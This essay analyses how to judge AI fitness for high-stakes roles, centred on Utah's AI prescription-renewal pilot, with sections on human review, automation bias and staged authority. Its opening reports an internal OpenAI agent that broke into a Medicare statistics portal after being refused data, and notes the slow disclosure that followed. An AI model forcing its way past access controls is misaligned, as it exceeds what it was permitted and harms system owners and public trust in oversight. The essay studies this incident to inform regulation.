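On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get data from a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site refused it certain information, and it broke in. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare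 breach* (2026), based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament, gives the dates of what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in, and the government doesn't notice |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency responsible for Medicare sees the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
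| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

The government heard nothing for 83 days, including at least 29 after OpenAI had recorded the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

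A human researcher who met the same refusal would probably have given up, if only for fear of prosecution. But people do break into computers despite that fear, and a company may respond to penalties more consistently than an angry or desperate employee. OpenAI also had records of what its agents had done, which let it disclose something that nobody outside the company appears to have noticed. Few employers have such records of their staff. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident is weak evidence of how often those models would do the same.

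The incentives seem to have been weakest for prompt reporting. A break-in that does little damage would lead to little compensation, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no strong reason to report it quickly. A legal deadline for notifying the victim, with a penalty for missing it, would address this. The deadline should start when the company discovers the incident, and the company should have to keep the records that make discovery possible so that it can't avoid the duty by not looking.

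### Who should have to prove fitness?

Most of the US appeals courts that have decided the question make employers prove that a disabled worker is a direct threat, partly because excluding someone out of fear or prejudice is unjust to them, a concern that does not apply to excluding an AI system.

That changes how much doubt a decision-maker should accept. Suppose clearing an unfit candidate costs 1,000 units of harm in each of the cases below. Dividing that by the cost of excluding a fit one gives k in the earlier formula, 1/(1 + k):

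| Candidate | Cost of excluding a fit candidate | Exclude if the chance of unfitness is above |
|---|---|---|
| Worker at a city hospital | 50 (10 to patients, 40 to the worker) | 4.8% |
| AI system at a city hospital | 10 (to patients) | 1.0% |
| AI system at a clinic with no doctor | 100 (to patients) | 9.1% |

An AI system lacks the worker's claim, so the city hospital should exclude it at a much lower level of doubt than it would a worker. But patients still lose something when the system is excluded. If they have no good alternative, that loss can be large enough to justify accepting more doubt about the system than the hospital would accept about a worker.

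The other reasons for placing the burden on employers mostly apply to the deployer too. Like an employer, a hospital that deploys an AI system knows its own orders, staff and safeguards. It can also refuse to buy the system until the developer supplies any missing evidence about the model. Patients have neither that knowledge nor that bargaining power. So if the evidence leaves it unclear whether a system is fit for a high-consequence role, the question should be decided against the deployer.

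Nobody can prove with certainty that a system is safe, so a developer could fairly object that an official who dislikes AI can always ask for one more test. The objection is much weaker if the regulator states in advance the highest failure rate it will accept and the evidence needed to show that a system meets that limit. An official who refuses a system that meets those terms should have to explain why.

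Rejecting an AI system doesn't stop people from using AI. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about their health at least once a month. If a regulator keeps a well-tested system out of a clinic, some patients will ask a chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose. But participants in Bean and colleagues' own study did no better with the three models than without them, so excluding those models from that role would have deprived the public of little. Claims about what the public loses when a system is excluded therefore need evidence, just as claims about its risks do.

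Sometimes a person's rights depend on the software. If a deaf pharmacist relies on AI captions to follow what colleagues say, the captions may be a disability accommodation. A hospital that bans them is then restricting the pharmacist as well as the software, and should have to justify the ban to the pharmacist.

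## Can restrictions make an unfit system fit?

An AI system that is too dangerous to use without restrictions may be safe enough with them. Restrictions serve the same purpose as reasonable accommodations for a worker with a disability, so a hospital deciding whether to use a system should judge the risk that remains with the restrictions in place.

### What each restriction changes

A restriction helps if it lowers the failure rate, the exposure or the severity, or if it stops failures before they do harm. The table gives examples for a hospital pharmacy.

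| Restriction | Example | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tasks | The system handles tablets for adults but not infusions for newborns | Failure rate and severity |
| Lower authority | It suggests a dose but can't release the drug | Errors that reach patients |
| Reversible actions | It releases one day's supply instead of a month's | Severity |
| Human approval | A pharmacist checks every order before release | Errors that reach patients |
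| Monitoring | The hospital audits a sample of orders each week | How long a fault lasts |
| Automatic stop | A separate program halts all orders if doses suddenly rise | How many patients a fault affects |

A restriction is more reliable if it works even when the AI system fails. For example, a hospital could instruct the system not to release opioids, but this works only if the system follows the instruction. A separate program that rejects every opioid order would block the release even if the system tried to make it.

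A hospital has no duty to make an AI developer's product acceptable by restricting its use, as it would have to make reasonable accommodations for a worker. It can reject the system if it decides that supervising it would cost too much.

Restrictions also can't make a system fit for a role if they leave the essential work to someone else. A worker with an accommodation must still be able to perform the essential functions of the job. If the carpenter with narcolepsy is safe only when a colleague does all the sawing, the employer still needs someone to saw. Similarly, if a doctor takes four minutes to renew a prescription, an AI system saves her three minutes when she can safely check its recommendation in one, but it saves her nothing when she has to question the patient and read the whole record again. In the latter case, the system may be fit to prepare renewals for a doctor, but the role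 of renewing prescriptions without a doctor is still unfilled.

### How much risk remains after human review?

Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 100,000 pharmacy orders wrong, and a pharmacist who caught 90% of the errors in a test checks every order. If she is equally likely to catch any error, about ten will reach patients. If a second pharmacist then checks the orders and also catches 90% of the errors, independently of the first, about one will.

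But people tend to miss the same things as the system if they work from the same information. Suppose 70 of the 100 errors are obvious, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the other 30 depend on a kidney test that neither the system nor the pharmacists can see. Each pharmacist catches 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones.

| Assumption | Errors left after one pharmacist | Errors left after two |
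|---|---|---|
| Each catches 90% of all errors, independently | 10 | 1 |
| Each catches 95% of obvious errors and 10% of hidden ones | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| The same, but trust in the system lowers the catch rate for obvious errors to 60% | 55 | 35.5 |

The original test could easily have missed this problem. If 94 of every 100 errors in it were obvious, a pharmacist with the catch rates in the middle row would have scored 90%.

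A second pharmacist catches only six of the 30.5 errors in the middle row. Giving the first pharmacist the kidney results would help much more. If she then caught 95% of all errors, five would reach patients.

### What happens when people review AI advice

The best evidence here that bad AI advice can make reviewers worse is an experiment that its researchers describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others. They worked with four set-ups:

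- no AI
- an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the patient's vital signs, with AI annotations marking the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The score measures how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases, so a fall of 100% means they could no longer tell them apart. A larger fall means they were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies than about those who were.

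Participants had handled some of these cases easily without AI. A hospital that measured its nurses' skill before introducing the system would therefore overestimate how many of the system's errors they would catch. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, so showing reviewers the relevant data may not protect them from a bad prediction.

The average result could still look excellent. If the predictions improved the nurses' performance by 60% in 19 cases out of 20 and worsened it by 108% in the other, the nurses would do about 52% better on average. Yet they would be useless as a safeguard in the case where the system failed. The researchers recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, does poorly and fails.

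The experiment has limits. Nearly all the participants were students, and they reviewed old cases instead of patients they could examine. The researchers also promote their own method for this kind of test. But the randomised study of knee scans described earlier also found that automation bias caused many of the clinicians' errors. A hospital can't solve the problem just by choosing senior reviewers, because the researchers report that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

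One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. This takes longer, so a hospital might do it for a random tenth of cases and use the results to estimate how many errors reviewers miss in the rest.

### Reviewers may lose their skills

A reviewer who spends years approving correct answers may also forget how to recognise a wrong one. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After the doctors had worked with AI assistance, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and other researchers dispute that the AI caused the decline.

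Bauer models how much practice a professional needs to keep this skill. Let h be the share of cases that she works through herself instead of merely approving, and π the share in which the AI fails. Her skill grows at a rate φ × π × h, where φ is how much she learns from failures. It fades at a rate γ × (1 − h), where γ is how fast she forgets. The two balance when

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

The share of cases that the professional must work through herself rises as the AI becomes more reliable, because she sees fewer failures to learn from. With Bauer's figures, a radiologist whose AI fails in 10% of cases would have to work through 92% of all cases herself, which would remove most of the time saved.

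That figure is probably too high, because the model assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. Radiologists learn from ordinary cases too, and the hospital could plant errors for them to practise on. Planted errors would also show how many mistakes each reviewer catches.

### Giving authority in stages

A hospital can begin with tight restrictions and relax them as it learns more about the system.

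| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Make decisions that nobody acts on | Its errors on current local cases, compared with the staff's |
| Supervised use | Recommend actions that a person must approve | Enough reviewed cases to test the failure limit, and the reviewers' catch rate on planted errors |
| Limited independence | Act alone on tasks where errors are mild or reversible | A full review of these actions afterwards, and patients' outcomes |
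| Wider use | Act alone on more tasks | The same evidence for each new task, with regular audits of the old ones |

The number of reviewed cases should depend on how dangerous the task is. Utah is testing a Nolla Health app that prescribes eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then checks at least 10% each month. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is probably below 3%. That may be enough for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be far too little for a blood thinner.

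Some triggers should stop the system from deciding a particular case. In another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, an AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. It must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe adverse effects, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Other triggers should suspend the whole system. Suppose a regulator allows one dangerous error in 10,000 requests and a system has handled 2,000. A system at that limit would have an 18% chance of making at least one such error in 2,000 requests, so one error is a reason to investigate. The chance of at least two would be less than 2%, so two would justify suspension. A single death may also justify a pause until engineers know whether other copies have the same fault.

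An update should also trigger a new review, because a monthly sample can be slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests a month, doctors review 5% of them, and an update raises the rate of dangerous errors to 1 in 100. About ten patients will be affected in the first month, but there is a 61% chance that the sample will contain none of these errors. Reviewing the system's responses to the first 300 requests after the update, before anyone acts on them, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

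### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system from the company Doctronic can eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The pilot began in January 2026, after the state waived some of its licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, limits the system to renewing existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start or change a treatment, or renew prescriptions for controlled substances such as opioids.

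The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs. Many are fairly harmless, such as vitamins and allergy tablets, but the list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that one drug has since been removed, while HealthDay reports two.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent version, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

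The agreement relaxes human review in three phases:

1. A doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal reaches the pharmacy.
2. Doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement specifies what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. It also doesn't require an updated system to return to an earlier phase.

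### The dispute over supervision

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. It also complained that the state hadn't consulted it. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

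The state refused, and officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good defence of the first phase, but it offers little support for the third, when most renewals would go out without a doctor's review. Without published pass marks, nobody outside the programme can tell what result would lead the state to cancel it.

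Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. In October, doctors still had to approve every recommendation, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

### What the results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results Utah published from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the percentages into counts per 1,000 requests.

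| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Only a second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated the case | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 22 disagreements shouldn't be counted as injuries, because doctors who disagreed with a renewal usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Doctronic rated the disagreements as posing no more than minor-to-moderate risk. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

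These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic. They also judged most renewals from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewing doctor might not know it was missing. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could catch such omissions if its doctors also examine patients' full records and contact some patients themselves.

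Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure is weak evidence that the AI can renew prescriptions safely. Urgent-care patients, such as someone with a sore throat, usually need treatment for a new problem, whereas a renewal can be dangerous because of a kidney problem the patient hasn't noticed.

The overcautious escalations make it tempting to loosen the system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune it to approve more renewals. If the system approved all 87 overcautious cases and one in 50 was dangerous, it would add 1.7 dangerous renewals per 1,000 requests. The state isn't in a hurry to reduce this caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

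### Choosing a failure and a limit

The most important failure to count is an unsafe renewal, one that a careful doctor with the full facts would refuse because it could seriously harm the patient. Counting only injuries would take too long and miss those that nobody traced to the drug. The slower harm that worries the medical board needs a separate safeguard, because each renewal of an outdated treatment may look harmless. The agreement therefore limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician.

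A reasonable comparison for the AI is how clinicians renew prescriptions now. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew them without any contact with the patient, so comparing the AI with a thorough consultation would be too strict. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly considers what information clinicians normally have before addressing whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record.

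Suppose that under the present arrangement, one unsafe renewal reaches a patient for every 1,000 requests, and one in 20 of these causes serious harm. At 100,000 requests a year, that is 100 unsafe renewals and five seriously harmed patients. If the AI must do no worse, its limit is one unsafe renewal per 1,000 requests.

The first phase can't show that the system meets this limit. Even if doctors found no unsafe recommendations among 250 requests, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 12 times the limit. If doctors catch only half of unsafe recommendations, it could be as high as 2.4%. If they found none in the 1,250 requests of the first two phases and missed nothing, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will review only 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires it to review all of them. That would leave 350 reviewed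 requests across both phases, and the rate could be as high as about 0.86% even if none of those contained an unsafe recommendation.

An average over all drugs is also weak evidence about the most dangerous ones. If ten of the first 250 patients take blood thinners, finding no errors among those ten is consistent with an error rate as high as 26%. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that doctors would review 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, which would be a much better test than the 250 patients in the agreement.

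### Is the system fit?

Whether restrictions make the system fit depends on how often it recommends unsafe renewals and how often people catch them. The table shows two sets of assumptions for 100,000 requests a year. The limit is 100 unsafe renewals reaching patients.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe renewals recommended | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share stopped by the reviewing doctor | 90% | 50% |
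| Share of the rest stopped by the pharmacist | 30% | 10% |
| Unsafe renewals reaching patients with a doctor's approval | 7 | 450 |
| Unsafe renewals reaching patients without it | 70 | 900 |

The system is fit to work with or without a doctor's approval under the favourable assumptions, but unfit even with approval under the unfavourable ones. Even if doctors found no unsafe recommendations in the first phase, the unfavourable assumptions could be true. If the system recommended an unsafe renewal in 1% of requests and doctors noticed half of these, they would still have a 29% chance of finding none in 250 requests.

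A shorter drug list could make the system fit for supervised use. Suppose 80% of the unsafe recommendations involve a few rarely requested drugs, such as blood thinners and drugs for irregular heartbeats. If the state removed these drugs, the unfavourable figures would fall to about 90 with a doctor's approval and 180 without it. The system would then meet the limit with a doctor's approval, and patients could still use it for most renewals.

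Utah is right to keep requiring a doctor's approval for now, because the system hasn't been shown to be fit to work without it and the deployer should bear the burden of that doubt. Utah should also remove the riskiest drugs until it has better evidence about them. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, similarly urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals unless there is independently validated evidence that they are safe.

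Better evidence need not be very expensive. To show that the system makes an unsafe recommendation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, doctors with full records would have to review about 3,000 requests and find no unsafe recommendations. Even if each review cost $39, the price of a Doctronic video visit with a doctor, all 3,000 would cost $117,000. The state could let the system work independently sooner for the safest drugs, as long as it required separate evidence for each more dangerous group.

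Insurance and the right to sue don't change this verdict. They could help injured patients obtain compensation, but they don't stop an unsafe renewal from reaching patients. Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, although the agreement doesn't require it. The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue, but in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello notes that courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases.

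The verdict could be different for patients who would otherwise go without their medicine. Suppose a gap in treatment would seriously harm one in 500 of them, or 200 in 100,000. Even under the unfavourable assumptions and without a doctor's approval, the AI would cause about 45 serious harms (900 ÷ 20), so these patients would be better off with it. But many people who use the service could afford to see one of Doctronic's doctors instead, at $39 for a video visit compared with $4 for an AI renewal. If Utah wants to help people who can't get or afford a doctor, it could pay for their visits, or allow autonomous renewals for them first.
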